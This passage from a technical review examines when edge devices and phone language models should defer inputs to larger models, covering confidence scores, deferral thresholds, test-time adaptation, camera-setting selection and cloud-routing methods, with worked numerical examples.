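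Moothedath and colleagues shuffled the images at random, so conditions never changed during a run. Their regret guarantee holds for any order of inputs, including those from a drifting sensor, but it only compares the algorithm with one fixed threshold. Suppose that for the first 10,000 inputs, the average loss is 0.05 lower with a threshold of 0.5 than with 0.9. Then the lens fogs, and the average loss becomes 0.10 lower with 0.9. By then the total loss is 500 lower with the 0.5 threshold, so the 0.9 threshold needs 5,000 foggy inputs to catch up. Switching as soon as the lens fogged would have reduced the loss over those inputs by 500, but the regret doesn't include that difference. Giving older losses less weight would make the algorithm switch sooner, but it would also make the threshold less steady in normal conditions.

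### Fewer checks if accuracy rises with confidence

Chattopadhyay and colleagues get a stronger guarantee by assuming that a higher confidence score never means a lower chance of being right. Their algorithms treat each confidence value separately, with 16 values in the tests. For each value, the device stores the number of labels $O$ it has received and the share $\hat{f}$ of its answers that were right. It then computes a cautious estimate of its accuracy:

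$$\text{LCB} = \hat{f} - \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \log t}{O}}$$

Here $t$ is the number of inputs so far and $\alpha$ sets how cautious the device is. The device accepts an answer only if 1 − LCB (the lower confidence bound) is below the deferral cost. Suppose answers with a certain confidence value are right 92% of the time, deferral costs 0.3 and $\alpha$ is 0.52. At the 10,000th input, the device needs about 99 labels for that confidence value before it accepts such answers.

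The simpler version, HI-LCB-lite, does the same small amount of computation for every input. The full version, HI-LCB, also uses the assumption about confidence. Once it has found that answers with confidence 0.7 are reliable enough, it accepts those with 0.8 without learning about them separately. For both versions, regret grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee slower growth.

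In simulations with 100,000 randomly drawn images and a deferral cost of 0.5, both versions of HI-LCB had much lower regret than Hedge-HI, an earlier algorithm that uses weights, but the total costs were much closer. On ImageNet, HI-LCB deferred 45.0% of the images and reached 91.1% accuracy, compared with 36.1% and 86.4% for Hedge-HI. From these figures, the cost per image is 0.314 for HI-LCB, about 1% lower than the 0.317 for Hedge-HI. The savings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were about as small.

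The guarantee holds when the mix of confidence values changes, but not when the accuracy at each value changes, as it does under a sensor fault. The tests used ordinary images with no shift. The formula also suggests that HI-LCB-lite would notice a fault slowly. In the example above, once the device has started accepting answers at that confidence value, it doesn't check another until it has processed about 10% more inputs. A device that has seen 10,000 inputs would wait for about 1,000 more, and one that has seen a million would wait for nearly 100,000. HIL-N checks a fixed share of its inputs throughout, so it does more checking while the sensor works but finds a fault sooner.

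### Two thresholds when a miss costs more than a false alarm

A device that looks for tumours or intruders can make two kinds of error with different costs. Moothedath, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Offloading for Cost-Sensitive Binary Classification at the Edge*, use two thresholds on the probability $f$ that the event is present. If the model is calibrated, a miss costs $c_m$ and a false alarm costs $c_a$, the device should defer when

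$$\frac{b}{c_m} \le f < 1 - \frac{b}{c_a}$$

If the penalty is 1 for a miss, 0.7 for a false alarm and 0.3 for deferral, the device reports "absent" when the probability of "present" is below 0.30, reports "present" when it is at least 0.57, and defers in between. A single threshold on the largest probability can't produce this rule, because its deferral range is always centred on 0.5. If the penalty for deferral is above about 0.41, a calibrated device should never defer.

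If the model isn't calibrated, the H2T2 algorithm learns the thresholds with weights and random checks, as HIL-N does. With 16 possible levels, it keeps weights for 136 pairs of thresholds. Its regret also grows at most in proportion to $n^{2/3}$. In simulations on medical images, phishing websites and photographs of cats and dogs, H2T2's cost was up to 55% lower than that of an algorithm that learns one threshold, although it was barely lower on the phishing data.

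H2T2 is the only one of the three that its developers tested on mismatched data. A network trained on chest scans classified 7,909 microscope images of breast tissue with 45% accuracy, missing cancer in 38% of all the images and giving false alarms in 17%. With H2T2, even at a deferral cost of 0.6, misses fell below 1% and false alarms rose to 28%. About 31% of the images are benign, so H2T2 gave a false alarm for roughly nine in ten of the benign images. Calling every image cancerous would cost about 0.22 per image without using the network. H2T2 detected that the network was nearly worthless, which is useful, but it can't make the network more accurate. The mismatch was present from the first image, so the test doesn't show how quickly H2T2 would react to a sensor that fails during use.

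### What if the larger model is wrong too?

All three algorithms and the simulations treat the larger model's answer as correct. In the test on breast tissue, only the small network misclassified the unfamiliar images. But a failing camera would send the same bad photograph to both models, so the larger model could also be wrong.

Large models do fail on bad photographs. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, photographed 1,000 scenes under six lighting conditions. Their dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, shows objects that don't emit light, whereas ImageNet-ES shows a glowing screen. With automatic exposure, DINOv2-g, which has 1.1 billion parameters, classified 62.8% of the photographs correctly, compared with 94.7% of the original images. OpenCLIP-h fell from 94.9% to 45.5%. A device learning from either model would receive wrong labels for more than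 a third of such photographs.

The 2023 paper by Moothedath and colleagues includes an extension for an imperfect larger model. Like the extended routing rule, it adds that model's expected cost of error to the deferral cost. But it assumes that the larger model's errors are independent of the small model's output. It also still updates the weights using whether the small model's answer was correct, which the device wouldn't know.

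To see what wrong labels do, suppose both models receive the same 1,000 degraded readings:

| Outcome | Readings |
|---|---|
| Both models right | 450 |
| Only the edge model right | 50 |
| Only the larger model right | 150 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 250 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 100 |

The edge model is right on 50% of the readings but agrees with the larger model on 70%, so a device that uses agreement to estimate the edge model's accuracy will overestimate it. If the penalty for deferral is 0.2, the device learns to defer, because the models disagree on 30% of the readings. But deferral would raise accuracy by only 10 percentage points, which is less than the penalty.

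If all errors are equally bad, the rate at which the two models disagree never underestimates the accuracy gained by deferring. It can overestimate the gain because it also counts readings where only the edge model is right and those where both are wrong in different ways. Wrong labels therefore cause needless deferrals. Errors that both models share have the opposite effect. If dirt covers a lens and both models report an empty road every time, they always agree, so the device stops deferring and appears to be perfect. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because deferring would return the same wrong answer.

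Checking for shared errors requires an answer that doesn't depend on the same sensor reading. A person could label a random sample of inputs on which the two models agree. If the models are right on all 50 inputs in a sample, the rate of shared errors among such inputs is below 6% with 95% confidence. An easier check is to take a second reading with different settings and send both readings to the larger model. If its answers often differ, they aren't safe to use as labels, although consistent answers could still be wrong. Researchers could test this in simulation by corrupting the input to both models, learning from the larger model's real answers and scoring the result against the true labels. None of the three papers does this.

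*Online Learning for Multi-Layer Hierarchical Inference under Partial and Policy-Dependent Feedback* (2026) extends the problem to several layers of models and gives each model its own error. A device would still need a way to find out what those errors are.

### Adapting the model on a microcontroller

Test-time adaptation changes a model's weights during use, without labels. The usual method is entropy minimisation, which adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of inputs to lower the entropy of the outputs. Computing the adjustment normally requires storing every layer's intermediate results, which takes far more memory than running the model. Many methods also update normalisation layers using the statistics of a large batch, often 64 images. But a microcontroller usually handles one image at a time, and engineers often merge the model's normalisation layers into other layers to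 save memory.

*TinyTTA* (Jia, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems by updating only a few small layers. Before deployment, it divides a network into blocks and trains an early exit for each. The device then keeps the blocks frozen and updates only the exit layers. An input passes through the blocks until an exit's entropy is low enough. The exits rescale their own weights instead of using batch statistics, so one image is enough for an update. For MCUNet, a small network, the entropy limit on CIFAR-10 was 1.12, which a prediction just meets if it gives one class a probability of 0.75 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine.

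They ran MCUNet on an STM32H747 microcontroller with 512 KB of working memory, using CIFAR-10 images with artificial corruptions at the highest severity.

| | MCUNet alone | With TinyTTA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 64.3% |
| Working memory | 82.8 KB | 123 KB |
| Flash storage | 290 KB | 375 KB |
| Time per image | 55.8 ms | 50.7 ms |
| Energy per image | 12.7 mJ | 11.5 mJ |

TinyTTA was faster despite the updates because many images stopped at an early exit. On a Raspberry Pi, the best of the other adaptation methods reached only 13.1% accuracy with one image at a time, not much better than guessing. A keyword network's accuracy fell about 33 points, from 86% on its usual test, when the speech was mixed with noises such as wind, rain and idling cars, and TinyTTA recovered 8 of those points.

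The gain of 4.1 points on the microcontroller may not all come from adaptation, because the comparison is between the original network and one that has newly trained exits and also adapts. Jia and colleagues measured the effect of removing several components in turn, but they don't report results for the new network with its exits frozen, so we can't tell how much of the gain required learning on the device.

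### Adaptation often makes a model more overconfident

Lowering entropy means raising confidence. If a model gives two classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, an update that lowers entropy might change them to 0.8 and 0.2, whether or not the first class is correct. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) found that, in models that process images and text, entropy minimisation lowered the entropy of both right and wrong answers, while a modified method raised it for the wrong ones.

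*Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) examined TENT, a widely used form of entropy minimisation, on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise. The calibration error tripled and kept rising with each round of updates, even though the noise stayed the same. On ImageNet-C, *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) found that expected calibration error (ECE) tended to rise as adapted models became more accurate than the original, although its own method kept both the error rate and ECE low. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists several other safeguards and notes that they need extra calibration.

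Adaptation can make a model overconfident, and in a cascade with a fixed threshold this can outweigh the gain in accuracy. Suppose an edge model is right on 600 of 1,000 inputs. The cascade accepts 400 of its answers, of which 60 are wrong, and sends the other inputs to a larger model that is always right. After adaptation the edge model is right on 640 inputs, but its confidence has risen so much that the cascade accepts 800 of its answers, of which 224 are wrong. The accuracy of the whole system falls from 94% to 78%. Learning the threshold at the same time may not solve the problem, because each update to the model can change how often it is right at a given confidence score.

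Entropy minimisation can also fail completely, because a model that gives the same answer to every input with complete certainty has the lowest possible entropy. Jia and colleagues showed a ResNet-50 that adapted to moderate fog by updating only its normalisation layers, but collapsed in the heaviest fog and predicted only a few of the 1,000 classes. A device with such a model would accept almost every answer instead of deferring. It could guard against this by storing the original weights and restoring them if one class suddenly dominates.

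Jia and colleagues measured accuracy, memory, time and energy, but did not measure calibration. Updating only a few layers may limit how much adaptation damages the confidence estimates, but this needs to be tested on a microcontroller before a device uses the adapted score for routing.

### Choosing the camera's settings

Adapting a model can't restore detail that a photograph didn't capture. On ImageNet-ES photographs taken with automatic exposure, adapting a ResNet-18 with TENT reduced its accuracy from 39.2% to 32.0%. Baek and colleagues' method, Lens, leaves the model unchanged and varies the camera settings instead. The camera photographs the scene with several combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture, the model classifies each photograph, and the device keeps the one with the highest softmax confidence. The same ResNet-18 reached 73.8% accuracy with Lens.

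| Model (parameters) | ImageNet-ES, automatic exposure | ImageNet-ES, Lens | Diverse, automatic exposure | Diverse, Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 (5 million) | 51.8% | 81.2% | 21.8% | 45.9% |
| ResNet-50 (26 million) | 32.1% | 78.6% | 17.6% | 43.3% |
| OpenCLIP-h (632 million) | 79.0% | 93.0% | 45.5% | 74.4% |
| DINOv2-g (1.1 billion) | 84.3% | 93.1% | 62.8% | 82.9% |

On ImageNet-ES, when Lens chose the camera settings for EfficientNet-B0 without seeing the correct answers, the model still beat OpenCLIP-h using automatic exposure. These results come from a real camera, but in a studio with still scenes.

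Taking only the 18 photographs with the shortest shutter times, instead of all 27, cuts the capture time from 2.41 seconds to 0.16 seconds. On ImageNet-ES, the ResNet-18 was just as accurate with those 18 as with all 27. On the objects that don't emit light, its accuracy fell from 34.6% to 25.1% because short exposures collect too little light, but it was still above the 13.1% it reached with automatic exposure.

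Those times don't include running the model. Baek and colleagues assume that it can process all the candidate photographs as one batch in no extra time, which isn't realistic for a small processor. At the 228 ms per image that Behera and colleagues measured for ImageNet on a Raspberry Pi, 18 candidates would take about four seconds.

Lens also depends on the confidence score it is meant to improve, and Baek and colleagues acknowledge that overconfidence can cause it to choose badly. Suppose a camera takes three photographs of a truck. The model labels the first two "truck" with confidence 0.70 and 0.75, and the third, which is very dark, "bus" with confidence 0.90. Lens keeps the dark photograph and gets the answer wrong. With a small network whose confidence barely falls under noise, Lens could even favor noisy photographs. Temperature scaling would rarely change which photograph it keeps.

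Trying more settings gives the model more chances to make a confident mistake. If each photograph had a 5% chance of producing one, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in 18 photographs would be about 60%. Photographs of the same scene aren't independent, so the real chance would be lower. Averaging the class probabilities over all the candidates might be safer. If the model gives "bus" 0.20 and 0.15 on the first two photographs, and "truck" 0.05 on the dark one, the averages are 0.50 for "truck" and 0.42 for "bus".

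Confidence worked better than the alternatives that Baek and colleagues tried. With scores designed to detect out-of-distribution inputs, the ResNet-18 reached at most 53.4% on ImageNet-ES, about 20 points less than with confidence.

In a cascade, the engineer has to choose the routing threshold using photographs that Lens has selected. The highest of 18 scores is usually higher than the score of a single photograph, so a threshold set on ordinary photographs would accept too many answers. The larger model may also need a different photograph from the edge model, because Baek and colleagues found that the best settings for one model could be poor for another, even for the same scene. The device could instead send two photographs with different exposures, which would double the data sent but also provide the second reading needed to check the larger model's answers.

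## Does confidence-based routing work for language models on phones?

Confidence-based routing helps small language models. When the confidence score comes from a single answer, though, routing usually improves accuracy by only a few percentage points over deferring the same number of questions at random. Comparing several answers to the same question has given larger gains but takes several times the computation. These tests used clean text and ran mostly on servers, not phones.

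### Why confidence in a sentence is hard to define

A classifier picks from a fixed list of classes, so one softmax output covers every possible answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time and computes a new softmax over its vocabulary at each step. The number of possible answers grows exponentially with length, and many mean the same thing. "Paris" and "It's Paris" have separate probabilities, so the probability of either wording understates the model's confidence in the answer.

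Multiplying the token probabilities also penalises long answers, so engineers usually average them. For $N$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, the average is

$$c = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

Perplexity is $1/c$, so low perplexity means high confidence. Averaging can hide low confidence in an important word. Suppose an assistant writes a 20-token sentence saying it has moved a meeting to Thursday. If 19 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and "Thursday" has 0.40, the average is still 0.95.

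Multiple-choice questions avoid these problems because the model only outputs a letter, and the softmax over the letters works like a classifier's. Much of the evidence on routing comes from such questions, so it probably overstates how well a confidence score would work on the messages and summaries that people ask phones to write.

### Four families of score

| Family | How to compute the score | Extra work on the device |
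|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Average the probabilities of the generated tokens, or ask the model whether its answer is true and take the probability of "True" | Almost none, or one short prompt |
| Agreement | Generate several answers and measure how similar they are | A full answer for each sample |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model to write a number | A few tokens, or a second prompt |
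| Trained probe | Train a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether the answer is right | One small network, plus labelled answers to train it |

Semantic entropy is a widely used measure of agreement. It groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. If five samples give D, A, B, D and C, the groups have shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is 1.92 bits, compared with zero for five identical answers.

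### The largest comparison

*Confident or Seek Stronger* (Chuang, Yu and colleagues, February 2025) compared eight scores from these families on eight language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers used 14 datasets of maths problems, common-sense questions, conversations and exam questions, and sent doubtful questions to either Llama-3.1-70B or GPT-4o mini. They tested more than 1,500 combinations.

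Trained probes and perplexity ranked right answers above wrong ones most consistently. The top three scores included both a probe trained on the dataset it was tested on and one trained only on the other 13 datasets, so a probe doesn't necessarily need labelled examples of the new task. Stated confidence ranked answers poorly, whether the model gave the number with its answer or in a second reply. The probability of "True" was erratic. For Phi-3.5-mini, it worked well on a set of arithmetic problems but failed on common-sense questions.

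The test may even have overestimated how well stated confidence works, because Chuang and colleagues discarded questions on which the model didn't give a number. A phone would still have to accept the model's answers or defer the questions in those cases.

On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, the 4-billion-parameter Danube model was nearly as accurate as the much larger GPT-4o mini on the 20% of questions where Danube was most confident. That is a good reason to answer those questions on the phone, but it doesn't justify keeping most PIQA questions there.

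### Can one threshold serve every task?

Chuang and colleagues also found that the spread of confidence scores depended mainly on the model and the scoring method, and hardly at all on the dataset. They used this to set thresholds for new tasks. For each dataset, they sorted questions from the other 13 into 30 bins by confidence, sampled 10% from each bin, and chose thresholds on this sample. At each deferral rate, accuracy on the held-out dataset was close to what thresholds chosen on that dataset would have given.

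A generic threshold therefore controls how many questions the phone sends, which helps an engineer with a fixed budget. It doesn't control how often the phone is wrong. Suppose one threshold defers 40% of questions on every task, and the model is right on 90% of questions in one task and 50% in another. Of every 100 questions, the phone defers at least 30 that it answered correctly on the first task, and it accepts at least 10 wrong answers on the second. If confidence scores have the same spread on easy and hard tasks, they can't be calibrated on both, and the phone might not defer more questions when a failing microphone makes them harder to answer.

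All 14 datasets are in English, so they don't test whether routing differs between languages. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, used one threshold for questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, and deferral rates differed between the languages by up to 30 percentage points. Giving each language its own threshold removed the gap with little loss of accuracy.

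### Smaller tests in 2026

Newer models have replaced the ones in the 2025 benchmark. For example, *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) reports that Apple's larger on-device model has 20 billion parameters and uses 1 to 4 billion of them at a time. Nobody appears to have repeated the full benchmark on current phone models, but several smaller studies overlap with it.

Nguyen (2026), in *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, of the same generation as Chuang and colleagues' models. The best score that needed no training was again the average log-probability of the tokens, which ranks answers in the same order as perplexity. Its AUROC was 0.65 to 0.71 on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard ten-option exam questions, and 0.72 to 0.83 on trivia. Asking the model beforehand whether it could answer gave an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.64 on the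 exam questions.

With these AUROC values, confidence-based routing produces modest gains. The next table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro, averaged over the three models, when the least confident answers go to a cloud model. Random deferral is calculated from the accuracy of the local models (35.8%) and the cloud model (78.7%).

| Share deferred | Accuracy, deferring the least confident | Accuracy, deferring at random |
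|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45.3% | 44.4% |
| 40% | 55.8% | 53.0% |
| 60% | 65.1% | 61.5% |
| 80% | 74.1% | 70.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from using the cloud model more often, and choosing questions by confidence adds at most about four points.

Hossen and colleagues found gains of a similar size in smaller and partly newer models. They paired models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families with models of 3 to 4 billion from the same family, and measured confidence as the gap between the two most probable options. With half the questions deferred to the larger model, choosing them by confidence beat choosing them at random by 1.4 to 4.7 points on reading comprehension and by 2.5 to 5.6 points on sorting texts by topic. It gave no consistent benefit on a multilingual version of MMLU-Pro, because the small models often gave high confidence to wrong answers.

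The larger models could have corrected many of those errors. Routing with advance knowledge of which questions the larger model would fix reached 33% to 36% accuracy on the exam questions, compared with 20% to 25% for routing by confidence. Confidence picked out those questions with an AUROC of 0.51, about the same as guessing.

### Training a router with semantic entropy

Routers can also be trained on confidence estimates, so that they don't have to compute them for each new question. Zhang, Mehradfar and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation for Efficient LLM Routing*, sampled answers from GPT-4 and a weaker model, Mixtral-8x7B, to 12,247 training questions. For each question, they labelled the model with the lower semantic entropy as the better choice, or recorded a tie if the two entropies were close. They trained routers to predict this label from the question alone.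 A deployed router therefore needs no sampling, and it can send a question to the stronger model before the weaker one writes anything.

The results depended heavily on the type of router. One router looks up similar training questions and weights them by similarity. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, it recovered half of GPT-4's advantage by deferring 27% of questions, while random deferral had to defer 51%. On school maths problems it had to defer 48%, and random deferral 49%. A router that used only the nearest training questions did worse than random deferral on MT-Bench, and one built on a small neural network did worse than random deferral on the maths problems and on a set of exam questions.

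Labels based on semantic entropy also reward consistent answers, even wrong ones. If the weaker model always gives the same wrong answer and GPT-4's answers vary, the label favours the weaker model. A router that sees only the question may also fail on unfamiliar topics. In Nguyen's tests, a simpler router of this kind, trained on correctness labels, had an AUROC of 0.66 on the type of exam question it was trained on and 0.55 on trivia. Mixtral is far too large for a phone, so the study is evidence about the training method, not about phone models.

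### CARGO: varying the instructions and stopping early

*Routing Without Training* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) introduces CARGO, which measures agreement on the device for each question. It compares the model's answers to the same question under different system prompts (the standing instructions that precede the question). One prompt calls for concise steps, another for a plan first, and another for a check at the end. The model always chooses its most probable token, so any differences between answers come from the instructions and not from random sampling.

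The device stops sampling once it knows the level of agreement well enough. After $k$ answers, of which $c$ match the most common one, it describes the true agreement $\theta$ by a Beta distribution, a standard way of representing uncertainty about a proportion:

$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha_0 + c,\ \beta_0 + k - c)$$

Here $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ encode the starting assumption about agreement. Suppose both are 1, which treats every level of agreement as equally likely, and the device stops sampling when the 95% interval is narrower than 0.5. Five identical answers give an interval from 0.54 to almost 1, so the device stops after the fifth. If half the answers match, it needs 12 answers. The device is more likely to defer when agreement is lower. A warm-up on sample questions adjusts this rule until the deferral rate reaches its target.

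Chen and colleagues compared CARGO with other routers on three local models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and six datasets, always deferring 30% of questions to DeepSeek-R1. CARGO was the most accurate in 16 of the 18 combinations, tied in one, and was 0.2 points behind a trained router in the other. These are the results on one set of maths problems:

| Local model | Random deferral | Stated confidence | Trained router | CARGO |
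|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 74.1% | 80.6% | 80.8% | 87.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 61.7% | 60.6% | 65.0% | 71.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.7% | 67.3% | 70.2% | 74.4% |

These gains are much larger than those from token probabilities in the other studies, but the comparison leaves out perplexity, the best untrained score in the 2025 benchmark. CARGO also returns the most common of several answers, and majority voting can improve a model's accuracy even without a cloud model. Researchers could separate the effect of voting from that of routing by giving the random router the same voted answers.

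Nguyen found that agreement between answers was a poor confidence score, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.60 on the exam questions. That test measured how many words only two answers shared, so two correct explanations in different words would count as disagreement. CARGO compares only the final answers of several attempts, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

CARGO gave little benefit with models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. On some datasets it was barely distinguishable from random deferral, because a very weak model can repeat the same mistake under every instruction.

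### What repeated sampling costs

Chen and colleagues ran CARGO on two data-centre processors and report no times for a phone. The nearest measurement is in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026), from models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters on an Apple computer. Five samples per question used about 640 tokens, compared with 2 to 120 for a single answer. At an assumed 20 tokens a second, 640 tokens would take 32 seconds and 120 would take 6. If the phone then defers the question, the user also waits for the cloud model.

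The 640 tokens are five times the study's limit of 128 tokens per answer, so the samples apparently ran to the limit instead of stopping at the chosen letter. Shorter samples and early stopping would reduce the number of tokens. Generating the samples in parallel would save time but use more memory.

The same study is weak evidence on accuracy because it used only 20 to 50 questions per test. Mudgal reports that token entropy was almost zero in 32 of 35 tests, whether answers were right or wrong, and that sampling still revealed uncertainty. In one example, a model produced "D" with an entropy of 0.000, and five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C. When the answer is a single letter, sampling only estimates the softmax probabilities, so nearly all the samples should have been D if its probability was near 1. Either the entropy calculation was wrong or the samples came from a different kind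 of prompt.

### Deferring one step of a task

A phone assistant may carry out several steps, such as finding a meeting, checking a room and moving the event. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) describes StepGate, which decides separately for each step whether to use the cloud. It combines token probabilities, agreement among samples, the validity of the command's format, earlier errors and the potential harm of a mistake. A step that changes or deletes something needs more confidence than one that only reads data.

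In 100 simulated tasks with a calendar, email, files and search, a 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 48% on its own, and a 7-billion-parameter model completed 82%. With 30% of steps deferred, StepGate completed 69%, compared with 57% for a router that chose one model for the whole task and 60% for deferring random steps. The 95% interval for StepGate's lead over random deferral is −0.6 to 18.8 points, so the confidence scores may have added nothing.

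### How phone makers choose between local and cloud models

The documentation that Google and Apple give app developers doesn't mention a confidence score. Google's *Hybrid inference*, a guide for Android developers, explains that an app can prefer the phone's model, prefer the cloud model, or use only one of them. With either preference, the app switches if its first choice is unavailable, for example because the phone is offline. Developers can also write their own rules based on network delay, battery level, processor load or the complexity of the request. Google's *Experimental hybrid inference and new Gemini models for Android*, a post from April 2026, describes the built-in method as a simple rule-based first solution and says more sophisticated routing will follow.

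An example in *Understand AI Logic hybrid inference* (2025), from Google's app-development platform Firebase, routes text by length, sending sentences of up to about 15 words to the phone's model and longer text to the cloud. Length is a crude guide to difficulty, since a short question can be very hard and a long message can be easy to proofread.

Apple leaves the choice between on-device and server models to app developers. Apple's *Adding server-side intelligence with Private Cloud Compute* advises them to test a feature with the on-device model first, and to use Apple's servers if the feature needs more reasoning or longer input. The app then selects a model for a whole session. For its own features, Apple says that tasks needing more computing power than the device has may go to the servers, and Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*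 describes the same split for Siri. Neither description explains how the software judges a request, so neither shows whether it uses the model's confidence.

### When the question comes from a microphone or camera

The routing studies above tested only clean text questions, not noisy speech or photographs. Chuang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues leave models that also take images to future work. Results from image classifiers suggest that a score that works on clean input may fail on noisy input, but they don't show which of the four families would fail first.

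When a separate program transcribes speech, the language model's confidence scores cannot detect transcription errors. Suppose a user in a noisy kitchen asks for a fifteen-minute timer and the transcript reads "fifty". The language model receives a clear, ordinary request, so its token probabilities are high, five samples agree, and a probe detects nothing unusual. A larger model given the same transcript would make the same mistake. If the transcript is right 70% of the time and the model handles 95% of correct transcripts properly, about 67% of its actions are right, although its confidence may be near 0.95.

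The phone could keep the recogniser's two best transcripts and run the language model on each. If one leads to a 15-minute timer and the other to a 50-minute one, the phone should ask the user or send the audio to a larger model. The larger model might transcribe the word correctly, but sending audio discloses more of what the microphone recorded than sending text. Apple uses its larger on-device model for dictation, and a model that takes audio directly could in principle reflect the noise in its token probabilities.

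Agreement scores have a similar problem with photographs. CARGO changes the instructions but not the picture, so the model could give the same wrong dose every time it reads a badly underexposed photograph of a medicine label. A second photograph with a different exposure would better test whether the answer is stable. To find out how much this matters, researchers could read the existing benchmark questions aloud, mix in recorded noise at several levels, and measure each score's AUROC and deferral rate on a phone.
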